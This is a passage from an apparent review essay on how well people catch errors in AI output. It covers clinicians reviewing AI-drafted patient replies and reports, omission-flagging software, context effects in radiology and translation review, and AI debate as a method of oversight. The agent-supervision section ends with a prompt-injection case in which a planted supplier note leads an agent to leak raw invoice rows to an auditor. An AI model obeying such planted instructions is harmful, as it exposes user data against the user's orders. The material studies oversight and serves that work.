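Judging first is one of several "cognitive forcing functions", design features that interrupt quick, habitual decisions. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, compared three of them in an online experiment with 199 lay people. Participants saw pictures of meals and swapped the ingredient highest in carbohydrates for a similar-tasting one with fewer. Some had to choose before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to click a button to see it, and some had to wait 30 seconds for it. Others saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately.

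The three forcing designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions compared with simply showing the explanation, but participants still followed wrong suggestions on meals they would have handled better alone. People also gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, which is an obstacle in a workplace, where staff may find ways round a step they dislike. The benefits went mainly to people who enjoy effortful thinking, who may need the help least. The carbohydrate puzzle is also very different from a doctor's judgement, although clinicians do use devices similar to the forcing designs, such as checklists and diagnostic time-outs.

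Training has a weaker record. The doctors in Pakistan had 20 hours of training and still did much worse with faulty advice. The training may have helped somewhat, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. Lyell and colleagues report that earlier attempts to reduce automation bias had little success. These included exposing people to the software's failures, teaching them about the bias and prompting them to verify.

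Another approach is to change which mistakes the AI makes. Taib and colleagues suggest that manufacturers set their software to miss as few cancers as possible, since readers seem better at dismissing a false mark than at finding an unmarked cancer. However, if low scores on the false marks reassured readers, this advantage might disappear with more strongly worded warnings. More marks also take more time. Readers in the experiment spent a median of 25 seconds on cases with no marks and 34 seconds on cases with four or more.

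## Experiments with errors in AI-written drafts

In most of the experiments above, clinicians chose an answer, such as whether to recall a woman or which disease a patient had. Editing a draft is more open-ended. Suppose a parent writes that a child keeps vomiting, and the AI drafts a reply about stomach viruses. Because the reply already has a topic and a structure, a doctor can improve every sentence without asking whether the child has a stomach virus. If the reply ends with advice on when to call back, it also looks complete, which makes a missing warning harder to notice.

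Drafts seem to influence what people send. In *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, a study of 122 physicians, access to drafts was associated with longer replies and more time spent reading messages. Clinicians also edit drafts a good deal. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation* describes them reordering AI-written notes and correcting names and doses. The review *Augmentation or erosion* raises the concern that fluent, confident text makes automation bias more likely, but none of the studies it covers tested this directly.

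### Drafted replies to patients

Joshua Biro and colleagues tested doctors on faulty drafts in a study published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. Twenty primary care physicians reviewed and edited 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, four of which contained serious errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four:

- One draft misspelled the name of a medicine.
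- One gave outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination.
- One failed to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot.
- One answered a message about a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, with general advice about stomach viruses.

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal*, the 20 doctors missed an average of two-thirds of the faulty drafts. At least 13 missed each of the four errors, and only five caught the diabetic emergency. One doctor corrected all four. The average catch rate, about a third, happens to match the rate assumed earlier for the invented discharge letters.

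Seven to nine of the doctors (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft without any edits. So for every error, at least four doctors edited the draft but left the error in. A hospital that treats edits as evidence of careful review would have counted these doctors as careful.

The doctors had the information they needed to catch the two missed emergencies, because recognising the danger took only the patients' messages and ordinary medical knowledge. But all 20 doctors worked from drafts, so the study can't show how many would have overlooked the same signs if they had written the replies themselves. Some might have, though it would be surprising if three-quarters had missed a textbook case of ketoacidosis.

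The researchers suggest that the doctors became less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. That is possible, but 18 messages is a short time for vigilance to wear off, and the study didn't vary how common the errors were. In ordinary use, serious errors are probably rarer than four in 18, which could lower the catch rate further. After the exercise, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% considered the drafts safe to use, so most of them apparently had little idea how much they had missed.

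### Drafted radiology reports

Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, had more encouraging results from a much smaller group. A qualified radiologist and two trainees each reported on 20 chest CT scans, editing a draft for half of them and a standard template describing a normal chest for the other half. GPT-4 had written the drafts from the original reports and, in half of the cases, had introduced one to three deliberate errors, such as invented or missing findings.

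The median time per report fell from 573 seconds with the template to 435 with a draft. An experienced radiologist then checked the signed reports and found an average of 0.27 clinically significant errors per report with drafts and 0.38 with the template. That is about 8 errors in 30 reports compared with 11 in 29, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A rough calculation from the published averages gives a range from 45 fewer errors per 100 reports with drafts to 23 more, so the study can't rule out substantial harm.

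The readers seem to have caught a fair share of the planted errors. About 15 of the 30 drafts contained at least one, and some contained three, yet only about eight significant errors remained across all 30 signed reports. But this conclusion doesn't hold if many of the planted errors were trivial, and the group of reports with planted errors was too small for a separate comparison. Still, there are good reasons why these readers might do better than Biro's doctors. A radiologist has to look through the whole scan anyway. The software also highlighted every abnormal finding in the draft, right or wrong, which would have drawn attention to invented findings but not to missing ones.

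The template was in effect a faulty draft, because it described every abnormal chest as normal until the reader changed it. Radiologists use templates in practice, so comparing drafts with them makes sense, but it doesn't show how either drafts or templates compare with starting from a blank page. Most of the time saved came from one reader, whose average fell from 717 to 398 seconds. Another reader's average rose from 947 to 1,015 seconds. Four of the seven authors worked part-time for a radiology AI company that one of them had co-founded.

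Larger studies with planted errors are hard to find, and more recent work has tended to measure overall report quality. In *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, junior radiologists who edited AI drafts scored 4.36 for report quality, compared with 4.12 for those who wrote their own. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, a non-randomised study of live use, found faster reporting with no loss of clinical quality. Neither result shows what share of the errors in the drafts readers caught. Average quality can rise even if readers miss most of the serious errors, as long as such errors are rare.

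When radiologists have no task except finding errors, they seem to find most of them. For *RadMatch* (2026), four radiologists marked errors in reports without knowing how many the researchers had planted:

| Planted errors in the report | Errors marked per reading |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 |
| 1–2 | 1.3 |
| 3–4 | 2.7 |
| 5–7 | 4.2 |

These are totals, so some of the marks may not correspond to planted errors, but the radiologists marked very little in the clean reports. They also worked under better conditions than a doctor trying to clear her inbox. The researchers meant every planted error to be clinically significant, but of the invented findings the radiologists marked, they rated 71% insignificant. Reviewers in other planted-error studies may therefore have left some errors in place because they saw them and considered them harmless. That could apply to a misspelled medicine, but is very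 unlikely to apply to the child with ketoacidosis.

### How often people notice omissions

Omissions appear to be the most common kind of error in AI-written clinical text. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites three audits of AI-written notes in which omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 147 AI summaries of patients' charts in which clinicians flagged 46 omissions and five unsupported statements.

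People can be very good at correcting errors that are visible in the text. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in healthcare, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. A misheard word often looks wrong, and a reviewer who was in the room knows what the speaker said. The paper also warns that omissions may be harder to spot.

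Fox and colleagues collected the published figures on how many omissions people notice. Their sources include Biro's experiment, Hui Shen and colleagues' study of emergency radiology reports, and a trial of software that flags omissions, which Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe in *CARE*. The figure from that trial is for clinicians working without flags.

| Study | Reviewers | Kind of omission | Share noticed |
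|---|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues | 20 primary care doctors | Missing warnings in replies to patients | About a quarter to a third |
| Bedi and colleagues | 3 clinicians | Important content missing from a summary | 50.4% |
| Shen and colleagues | 12 radiologists | Missing words in a report | 61.8% (range 42–92%) |

Fox and colleagues also list results for two physicians who judged whether clinical texts contained an error. They were right 81% and 69% of the time. The errors were all wrong statements, so the scores don't measure how well the physicians notice omissions.

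The 61.8% is probably too high for most purposes, because a missing word can make a sentence read oddly, and a reviewer can notice that without consulting anything else. The discharge letter still reads normally without the blood thinner, so a reviewer would have to check another source to notice the omission.

The 50.4% comes from clinicians who had the source open and were told to highlight important content missing from the summary. Few reviewers work under such favourable conditions. The figure also averages three clinicians, who found 70%, 63% and 20% of the omissions. The answer key came from an AI model, GPT-5, and only 15% of the sentences the clinicians highlighted counted as omissions under it. The clinicians' standard for what a summary should include evidently differed from the one behind the key.

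Fox and colleagues conclude from Biro's results that people miss omissions "but not selectively", unlike the AI systems they tested. Four errors are too few to settle that, since only two are errors of commission (the misspelled medicine and the outdated vaccine advice) and two are mainly omissions (the missed emergencies). The errors also differ in what it takes to catch them, because a doctor needs attention to spot a misspelling, current knowledge to spot old guidance and a diagnosis to spot ketoacidosis. The labels are debatable too, since a reply about stomach viruses leaves out the emergency and also gives a wrong explanation. The sample of doctors was also small. Five of the 20 caught the diabetic emergency, which is consistent with a true catch rate anywhere from about 11% to 47%.

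In Bedi and colleagues' trial, clinicians without flags removed or rewrote 47% of the unsupported sentences in the summaries, close to the 50.4% of omissions they highlighted. But the researchers had told them to look for missing content, and a clinician may rewrite a false sentence for its style without noticing that it is false. Reviewers who aren't told to look for omissions might still miss far more of them than wrong statements.

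### Flagging what is missing

CARE, the software in that trial, shows reviewers sentences from the source record that a summary seems to have left out. An AI model scores each source sentence on its importance and on how likely the summary is to omit it. CARE displays the sentences that pass a threshold on both scores.

The developers set the thresholds using documents with known omissions. They start with thresholds so low that CARE displays nearly everything, then try stricter settings in a fixed order until a statistical test no longer supports the claim that CARE hides at most 15% of a document's omissions on average. From the settings that passed, they choose the one that gives reviewers the least to read. The claim holds with 95% confidence for documents of the same kind.

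With these settings, CARE displayed about 90% of the omissions in five sets of documents. However, it also displayed 236 of the 358 sentences in the average hospital record. A doctor checking the discharge letter might well find the note about the paused blood thinner among them, but she would have to reread two-thirds of the record. CARE also left at least one omission hidden in 56% to 94% of the long documents, because its target limits the share of omissions it hides but doesn't require it to find them all.

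Bedi and colleagues tested the flags by having three clinicians review 25 documents each, with flags on a random 37 of the 75. The clinicians highlighted missing content and edited the summaries. All three were co-authors of the paper, so they were not neutral users. The flags came from an earlier version of the software, which found fewer omissions.

| | Without flags | With flags |
|---|---|---|
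| Omissions flagged or highlighted by the clinician | 50.4% | 79.0% |
| Omissions highlighted by the clinician | 50.4% | 60.3% |
| Omissions flagged by the software | – | 56.7% |
| Omissions highlighted by the clinician but not flagged | – | 22.3% |
| Minutes per review | 11.4 | 11.3 |

The paper's main result, 79.0%, counts every omission the software flagged, whether or not the clinician reacted to it. The clinicians' own detection rose by about ten points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

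The table also shows that clinicians who were given flags highlighted about two-thirds of the flagged omissions and about half of the unflagged ones. Clinicians without flags had also found about half, so the flags don't seem to have made anyone careless about the rest of the record. This is more reassuring than the mammography experiment in which readers found far fewer of the cancers that the AI had left unmarked. This interpretation assumes that the flagged omissions were no easier to find than the unflagged ones.

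The clinicians still left a third of the correctly flagged omissions unhighlighted. They may have seen no point in marking a sentence that the software had already marked. Or they may have stopped taking the flags seriously, since only 17.7% of them, or four to five of the 25 in a typical review, were correct according to the answer key.

The flags showed reviewers more omissions but do not seem to have made the edited summaries more complete. This matters because a family doctor who receives a summary benefits only from what the hospital doctor adds to it. GPT-5 checked 70 of the edited summaries and found that editing had reduced the omission rate by about 12 percentage points both with and without flags. No clinician scored these summaries, so the check could have missed a difference.

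More accurate flags might help reviewers catch omissions by giving them more reason to read the flags. Lin and colleagues trained a model on 5,000 hospital admissions to predict which sentences in the notes clinicians had included in their own summaries. Two clinicians then judged the ten strongest candidate omissions for each of 25 AI-written summaries. On average, at least one clinician confirmed 5.6 of the ten, compared with 3.3 when a general-purpose language model had judged importance. However, Lin and colleagues didn't test whether reviewers who see such flags catch more omissions. A model trained on old summaries may also reproduce their gaps. If doctors have often forgotten to mention when to restart a paused medicine, the model could rate the restart date as unimportant.

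### Listing the facts first

AI systems that check other AI systems' notes are also poor at detecting omissions. Fox and colleagues built 500 pairs of notes, each with a complete note and a copy in which a single fact had been removed, added or altered. Eight versions of an AI checker then scored the notes against a transcript of the consultation. Counting ties as half, the checkers scored the copy below the complete note 79% to 94% of the time when a fact had been added or altered, but only 50% to 63% of the time when one had been removed. Guessing would give 50%.

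When a note omits a fact, an AI checker, like a human reviewer, has nothing in the note to look up. Fox and colleagues therefore split the question "Is anything missing?" into steps. One model listed the facts in the transcript without seeing the note, producing just under 40 per note. Another model then decided whether the note contained each fact, which meant answering questions with definite answers, such as "Does the note record the allergy to clindamycin?" On the pairs used for this test, the method ranked 79% of the omissions correctly, compared with 57% for an ordinary checker.

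The list accounts for only about a third of that gain. When the researchers gave the ordinary checker a similar list but still asked for a single overall score, it reached 63%. An overall score can hide one missing fact among 40. On average, complete notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts and notes with an omission contained 92.9%, a difference too small to be of much use in telling them apart. Fox and colleagues got better results from the separate answers by flagging any note that lacked a fact graded as critical.

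This rule flagged 25% of the notes with an omission and 2.7% of the complete ones. A single prompt that told a model to work through the same steps flagged 37% and 6.2%. Both methods missed most omissions, and they almost never flagged a fact missing from its proper place if the note repeated it elsewhere. Among notes from commercial products, the rule flagged 52% of those with a confirmed omission, but also 22% of those in which reviewers had found no error. Comparing a note with a list of expected facts does little to reveal invented ones, so a hospital would need a separate check for those. Fox and colleagues sell evaluation tools, though they have published their test notes and prompts.

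The researchers didn't test whether a fact list helps human reviewers. In their closest test, a physician among the authors reviewed ten notes for which the list-based checker and an ordinary one gave different results. The physician didn't know which checker had produced which result, and agreed with the list-based one all ten times. In six of the notes, that checker had identified the fact that the researchers had removed. A clinician can apparently confirm an omission once it is pointed out, but this test doesn't show that she would have found it with a list.

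People may gain less from a list than AI checkers do, because a doctor already knows roughly what a letter about pneumonia should contain, while the AI checkers started out little better than guessing. A list could still help a tired doctor by replacing a vague question with specific ones. But 40 questions at five seconds each would take over three minutes for one consultation, and a long hospital stay would produce many more questions. Doctors might start ticking boxes without looking. If an AI wrote the list, they might also stop looking for facts missing from it. A trial could give the list to a random half of the reviewers and count the omissions that remain in the letters each group signs.

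## Experiments that change how much the reviewer sees

In most of the experiments so far, researchers varied the AI's advice and gave everyone the same evidence. Other researchers have kept the material being judged the same and varied the context shown with it. Their participants read scans, compared translations or answered questions about stories, and few were reviewing AI output as part of a job. But the comparisons are direct, so they give a fair idea of how much context helps and which kinds do.

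### Scans with and without the patient's history

Radiologists usually receive a scan with a short request that describes the patient's symptoms and the referring doctor's question. *The effect of clinical information on radiology reporting* (Castillo, Steffens and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 20 studies of how such information affects the report. The studies were of middling quality, with a median score of 4 out of 9 on a standard checklist. Most of the 16 that measured accuracy found an improvement. According to Castillo and colleagues, *Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests Read With and Without Clinical Information* (Loy and Irwig, 2004) had reached the same conclusion.

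A general patient history sometimes improves accuracy very little. *Radiology reporting* describes an experiment by Tudor in which five experienced radiologists read the same X-rays twice, five months apart. Their accuracy was 77% without clinical information and 80% with it. Cooperstein and colleagues found no significant difference between reading with and without the history when five readers interpreted 247 chest X-rays, although the history added 6.5 seconds per case. Song and colleagues found a clearer gain when they gave readers the patient's chart as well as the request. Accuracy rose from 0.75 to 0.84 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

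Telling readers where to look helped more reliably. Rickett, Finlay and Jagger showed seven readers 50 X-rays of injured limbs. The readers were right 72% of the time with a vague description such as "injured hand" and 80% of the time with the exact site of the symptoms. Sarwar and colleagues added a drawing that marked where a patient's foot hurt. Readers then found 73% of subtle fractures instead of 67%, raised no more false alarms and worked slightly faster.

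The same kind of hint can mislead. Doubilet and Herman showed readers a few chest X-rays with either an unrelated history or one that fitted the abnormality. The readers found 38% of the abnormalities with the unrelated history and 84% with the fitting one, but all nine of their false alarms also matched what the history had led them to expect. Babcook, Norman and Coblentz gave four readers ambiguous chest X-rays of children. When the history suggested bronchiolitis, a lung infection, the readers reported more signs of it on normal X-rays. In a study of CT scans by Leslie, Jones and Goddard, the request contained wrong information in five cases, and in three of those the report became less accurate after the reader saw the request.

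*New methods give better estimates of changes in diagnostic accuracy* warns that simple comparisons can also exaggerate the benefit. A fever and a cough make pneumonia likely before anyone looks at the X-ray, so a reader who knows about them can be right more often without seeing anything more on the image. But the referring doctor already knew about the fever and learns nothing from a report that only reflects it. The paper's fairer test combines the history with readings made with and without it, then compares the accuracy of the two combinations. Similarly, if an AI based its conclusion on the referral note, a doctor who agrees after reading the same note has not added much of a check.

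The timing of the context matters too. Berbaum and colleagues had nine readers interpret 64 X-rays of children. The readers got no patient history, got it before seeing the image, or got it after looking at the image. On the same scale as before, accuracy was 0.675 with no history, 0.745 with the history first, and 0.693 with the history afterwards, which was not significantly better than with none. Readers who had already inspected the image apparently didn't look again with the history in mind. A doctor who reads an AI's draft before opening the chart might have the same difficulty, though Berbaum and colleagues didn't test that.

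Asking a specific question had by far the largest effects. In Cohen and Ellett's study of X-ray reports on children with feeding tubes, 134 of 141 reports gave the position of a newly placed tube when the request asked about it, compared with only 4 of 13 when it didn't. Aubin and colleagues found that readers always described the arteries in the neck when the request asked about them and never did otherwise. The radiologists may well have seen the tubes and arteries and thought them not worth mentioning, so these figures measure reporting more than perception. They are still relevant to omissions, because a finding left out of a report is an omission even if the radiologist saw it.

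### Earlier mammograms

An earlier image is a different kind of context, because it shows whether something has changed. Akwo, Trieu and Lewis (2023), in *Does the availability of prior mammograms improve radiologists' observer performance?*, reviewed 15 studies that compared reading with and without earlier mammograms. Experiments by Thurfjell, Sumkin, Hakim and Soh, each with colleagues, give the following results:

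| Experiment | Cancers called positive, without earlier images | With them | False alarms among other women, without earlier images | With them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thurfjell, 3 readers | 69% | 62% | 13% | 4% |
| Sumkin, 12 readers | 73% | 71% | 37% | 28% |
| Hakim, 8 readers | 85% | 81% | 50% | 33% |
| Soh, 10 readers | 76% | 80% | 13% | 9% |

Earlier images cut false alarms in every row, by 4 to 17 percentage points, although the difference in Soh's experiment was not significant. Akwo and colleagues conclude that earlier images leave sensitivity unchanged. That may be slightly generous, since readers who had them called fewer cancers positive in three of the four experiments. These differences are small and some are probably due to chance, but they fit the NHS arbitration study, where readers apparently dismissed real cancers because they saw no change from earlier images.

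Larger datasets seem to show a bigger loss of sensitivity when radiologists have earlier images, but they compare different women. In records of more than a million American mammograms, Yankaskas and colleagues found a sensitivity of 79% with earlier images and 87% without. Women without earlier images include those at their first screen, whose cancers may have been growing for longer and so be easier to see. In *The Impact of Prior Mammograms on the Diagnostic Performance of Radiologists* (2023), Trieu, Borecky and colleagues analysed readings by 612 radiologists and also found higher sensitivity without earlier images. Again, the cases with earlier images appear to have been different from those without.

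More context therefore doesn't necessarily help people catch more. Readers who had earlier mammograms for comparison mainly learned what they could safely ignore. The same effect in a review step would mean fewer wrongful overrides and a catch rate that is about the same or slightly lower.

### Single sentences and whole documents

Machine translation offers a closer parallel to reviewing AI-written text. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan et al., 2018) defined parity as no statistically significant difference between people's quality scores for machine and human translations. Its system met that standard, but the scorers judged sentences one at a time.

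Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, took the same translations and asked professional translators to choose between the human and the machine version. Four of them saw the Chinese source and judged which version conveyed it better. Another four saw only the English and judged which was better written. Each group judged both single sentences and whole articles, which averaged about eight sentences. Leaving out ties, they preferred the human translation this often:

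| Question | Single sentences | Whole documents |
|---|---|---|
| Which conveys the source better? | 86 of 189 (46%) | 104 of 178 (58%) |
| Which is better English? | 106 of 172 (62%) | 99 of 143 (69%) |

When judging meaning, the translators had no clear preference between versions of single sentences, but they preferred the human version of whole documents. Their preferences on the quality of the English shifted less, and that shift could be due to chance. The study measured preferences, not what share of errors the translators would catch, and the translators often disagreed with one another.

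One of the articles was about an app whose name the human translator always gave as "WeChat Move the Car". The machine called it "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move" in different places. A judge who sees only one sentence can't tell that the name changes, but a reader of the whole article could easily think there were three apps. Pronouns cause similar trouble. Picinini and Castilho (2025), in *Context-Aware Monolingual Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, give the example of a Portuguese translation that refers to Notre Dame as "he". The pronoun is grammatical, and is wrong only because an earlier sentence established that Notre Dame is a cathedral, and the Portuguese word for cathedral is feminine.

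The size of the 2018 gap is now mostly of historical interest. The system that Läubli and colleagues tested translated each sentence separately, so it could not keep a name consistent across sentences. Newer systems can take in the whole document. Evaluators also changed their methods. They tried giving each document a single score, but judges' scores agreed poorly. The field then settled on a compromise in which judges see the full document but score each sentence or paragraph separately.

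In *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation*, Kim, Zouhar and colleagues (2026) tested whether this compromise works. Ten professional translators scored Korean translations of English texts out of 100 and highlighted the errors. They saw some segments alone, some in a normal document and some in a scrambled document. The scrambled documents combined segments from different translation systems, so names, tone and politeness could change from one segment to the next. If the translators were using the context, the scrambled documents should have scored lower. The average scores were 85.6 for segments alone, 86.1 in normal documents and 86.9 in scrambled ones, and the translators marked about as many errors in the scrambled documents as in the normal ones.

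Readers could notice the incoherence. When three readers saw a normal and a scrambled version of the same passage side by side, and had to say which was the work of one consistent translator, they chose the normal one 87% of the time. Kim and colleagues conclude that the scoring method is at fault, because it gives judges nowhere to record a problem with the document as a whole. Alternatively, the translators may have noticed the changes but considered them harmless. Either way, displaying the context didn't affect the verdict. Like the reports on feeding tubes, this suggests that reviewers need a question that requires the context as well as access to it. A doctor asked to approve a letter paragraph by paragraph could approve one in which a dose differs between two paragraphs, even with the whole letter on the screen.

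### The translation without its source

Picinini and Castilho had four professional translators look for errors in full Portuguese translations, first without the English source and a week later with it. For texts translated by a single system, the translators marked an average of 24 errors without the source and 29 with it. When they compared two systems, the source made almost no difference to the average counts. The researchers then checked all 333 reported errors and judged that 98% were detectable from the translation alone.

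The 98% comes from sorting errors that people had already found, and an error can look obvious once somebody has pointed it out, so the figure is weak evidence against the argument that many errors are invisible without the source record. One of the translators marked 6 errors in the single-system texts without the source and 17 with it. The researchers also hadn't planted any errors, so the total leaves out any fluent mistranslation that everyone missed in both rounds. Six of the eight errors that required the source were major, compared with 44% of the rest. Eight errors is a very small sample, but it makes sense that a smooth sentence with the wrong meaning would be both serious and hard to see.

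Bad translation also tends to leave signs in the text, such as a wrong gender or an odd choice of word, whereas nothing in the discharge letter shows that the blood-pressure dose is wrong.

### Excerpts chosen by an advocate

When an AI summarises a long record, it also chooses which parts the reviewer sees. Researchers have studied an extreme version, in which the person who selects the evidence may be trying to mislead. A judge who isn't allowed to read a science-fiction story has to choose between two answers to a question about it. An adviser who has read the story argues for one answer and can show the judge short quotations, which the software marks as genuine. In the debate version, a second adviser argues for the other answer. The research is meant to help people supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

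Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, mostly used students from a university debating team as advisers. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used AI advisers. A single adviser argued for the wrong answer half of the time. Human judges chose the right answer this often:

| Experiment | No adviser | One adviser | Two opposed advisers | Full text |
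|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human advisers | – | 74% | 84% | about 92.5% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 as adviser | – | 80% | 78% | about 92.5% |
| Khan and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo as adviser | 60% | 78% | 88% | at least 89% |

Michael and colleagues estimated their full-text figure from debaters' ratings of the questions, and Khan and colleagues took theirs from an earlier study of people who could read the story without a time limit, so neither figure comes from the experiments' own judges. This makes the comparison less certain, but a second adviser seems to have recovered roughly half or more of the accuracy that judges lost when one adviser replaced the text, both with human advisers and with GPT-4 Turbo. With the earlier GPT-4, a second adviser recovered none of it.

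The experiment with a single human adviser can also be read as a review step. When the adviser argued for the wrong answer, judges accepted it 40% of the time, so their catch rate was 60%. Their overall accuracy was 74%, which implies that they rejected about 12% of the right answers. These judges could ask questions and knew that the adviser was wrong half the time. A doctor using a mostly reliable AI has less reason to be suspicious, although the AI usually isn't trying to deceive her.

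### How an opponent restores what is missing

A judge with one adviser can check that each quotation is real but can't tell what the adviser left out. An opposing adviser who has read the same story and wants to win will quote any passage that contradicts the first adviser, and the judge can then weigh it. In the discharge letter example, a second AI assigned to argue that the letter was unsafe might quote the note about the paused blood thinner.

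The mistakes that Michael and colleagues analysed fit this explanation. In 13 of the 25 wrong decisions with a single human adviser, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of an adviser who was defending the wrong answer. That problem disappeared in debates, where judges also needed to see less of the story (3.5% on average, compared with 5.8% with a single adviser) and finished in fewer rounds. One likely reason is that an opponent would probably have attacked a false claim, so the judge doesn't need to see a quotation for every claim that goes unchallenged.

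The benefit of debate depends on an opponent who knows the evidence and uses it. In 11 of the 24 mistaken decisions after debates, the honest debater had overlooked something useful in the story. In 9, the judge missed a clear argument that the honest debater did make. GPT-4 was a poor opponent in 2023 because it repeated quotations and rarely engaged with the other side, which may be why debate brought no benefit in that experiment. Khan and colleagues used better AI advisers and did find a benefit. In tests with AI judges, they also found that more persuasive advisers led to more accurate decisions in debates but misled judges more when advising alone. They expect debate to work much less well without verified quotations, because an adviser could then invent a version of the story in which the wrong answer was right.

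### Why early debates did not help

Two earlier experiments with the same kind of story found no benefit. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) gave judges 90 seconds with the whole story open. Some saw only the story, some also saw quotations supporting each answer, and some saw the story, the quotations and a written argument for each answer. Depending on how the researchers had picked the wrong answer, accuracy was 63–70% with the story alone, 72–74% with quotations, and 68–72% with quotations and arguments.

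The quotations helped judges and saved them time. Judges typically took 54 seconds with quotations and 69 seconds without. Clicking on a quotation took the judge to its place in the story, like a link from a draft to the source record. Adding the arguments gave no further benefit. Each side had written its argument without seeing the other's, so neither pointed out what the other had left out. About a quarter of the judges who answered a survey said they distrusted the arguments.

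The missing rebuttals can't fully explain why the arguments didn't help. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues added counter-arguments and allowed judges five minutes in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). Judges were right 74.8% of the time with the story and quotations alone and about 72% with the arguments as well, a difference that could be chance. More probably, the arguments didn't help because the judges were missing little context. They could search the story themselves, and even those without arguments saw quotations for both answers. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from the wider literature, in which debate has less of an advantage when the judge can see the text, because part of what debate does is find evidence.

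Debate can still help a little when no text is hidden. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate between AIs, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after a single AI argued for one side. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used unfamiliar scientific and technical topics and made sure that about half of the judges started with a mistaken view. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser made no significant difference.

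The judges in that experiment improved, but only to a little above the 50% expected from guessing. With about 90 judges, the difference from 50% could be chance. In a separate experiment, groups of judges who discussed the question after reading the debate did no better than before the discussion (63.0% and 62.2%). They had all read the same debate, so the discussion gave them little new evidence.

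### Choosing what to show

The gains in these experiments were measured on different scales but were roughly similar in size. Knowing the exact site of an injury added about eight percentage points, seeing quotations beside a long story added a little less, and adding an opponent to a single human or capable AI adviser added about ten. None of these required people to read the whole source. By contrast, a general history added little in some experiments, and earlier mammograms mainly reduced false alarms.

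In the few studies that measured it, extra material added less time than one might fear. The more serious problem was where it directed people's attention. A patient history that made readers look for one disease also made them see it where it wasn't. Long written arguments may have distracted judges slightly from better evidence, though the drop in accuracy was too small to be sure.

The translation experiments come closest to the review of AI drafts, but their participants compared or scored texts rather than deciding whether to send them. No experiment in this section both gave people an AI draft to approve and varied how much of the source record they could see, so applying the results to the discharge letter is partly guesswork. The results suggest giving the doctor a short account of what happened to each medicine, with links to the notes, before she reads the draft, and asking her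 whether every paused medicine has a restart date. Access to the chart alone would probably help less, since clinicians in the trial of omission flags had the source open and still missed about half of what the summaries left out.

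## Experiments with people supervising AI agents

An AI agent works towards a goal by taking steps on its own, such as opening files, running code or visiting websites. The person supervising it usually sees a log of the steps, a summary at the end, or a request to approve the next step. Each of these shows only part of the source record, which consists of the agent's instructions and everything it read and did. Researchers have begun to test which errors people catch with each kind of view, mostly in small studies.

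### Approving a single action

An action can look harmless on its own and still break the user's instructions. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Partway through, instructions planted in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient, and the file name is ordinary, so only someone who knows how the agent made the file can see the problem.

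The researchers asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt. One kind contained the same facts as the full log, plus a sentence connecting them, for example, that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows.

| Prompt | Unsafe requests denied | Safe requests denied | Median time |
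|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, user's instructions and full log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 39 seconds |
| Same facts, with the consequence stated | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33 seconds |

This is fairly direct evidence that reviewers catch more when they see more of the source record. The full log raised the catch rate by half compared with the short description, though decisions took more than twice as long. The further gain from stating the consequence could be due to chance, and it disappeared for violations that depended on a chain of several steps. The stated consequences were also always accurate, but in real use software would have to work them out and might get them wrong.

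Volunteers who saw more context also denied more safe requests. According to the break-even formula, each of the four prompts would reduce the number of mistakes only if more than about 15% of requests were unsafe, though a needless denial usually does less harm than an unsafe approval. In real use, the low-prevalence effect would probably lower the denial rates for both safe and unsafe requests.

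Uninformative approval prompts also cause problems outside the laboratory. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) links 31 of 290 reports of agents mishandling files to prompts that showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, approving a routine-looking request to run "python3 setup.py" lets the agent run whatever the script contains.

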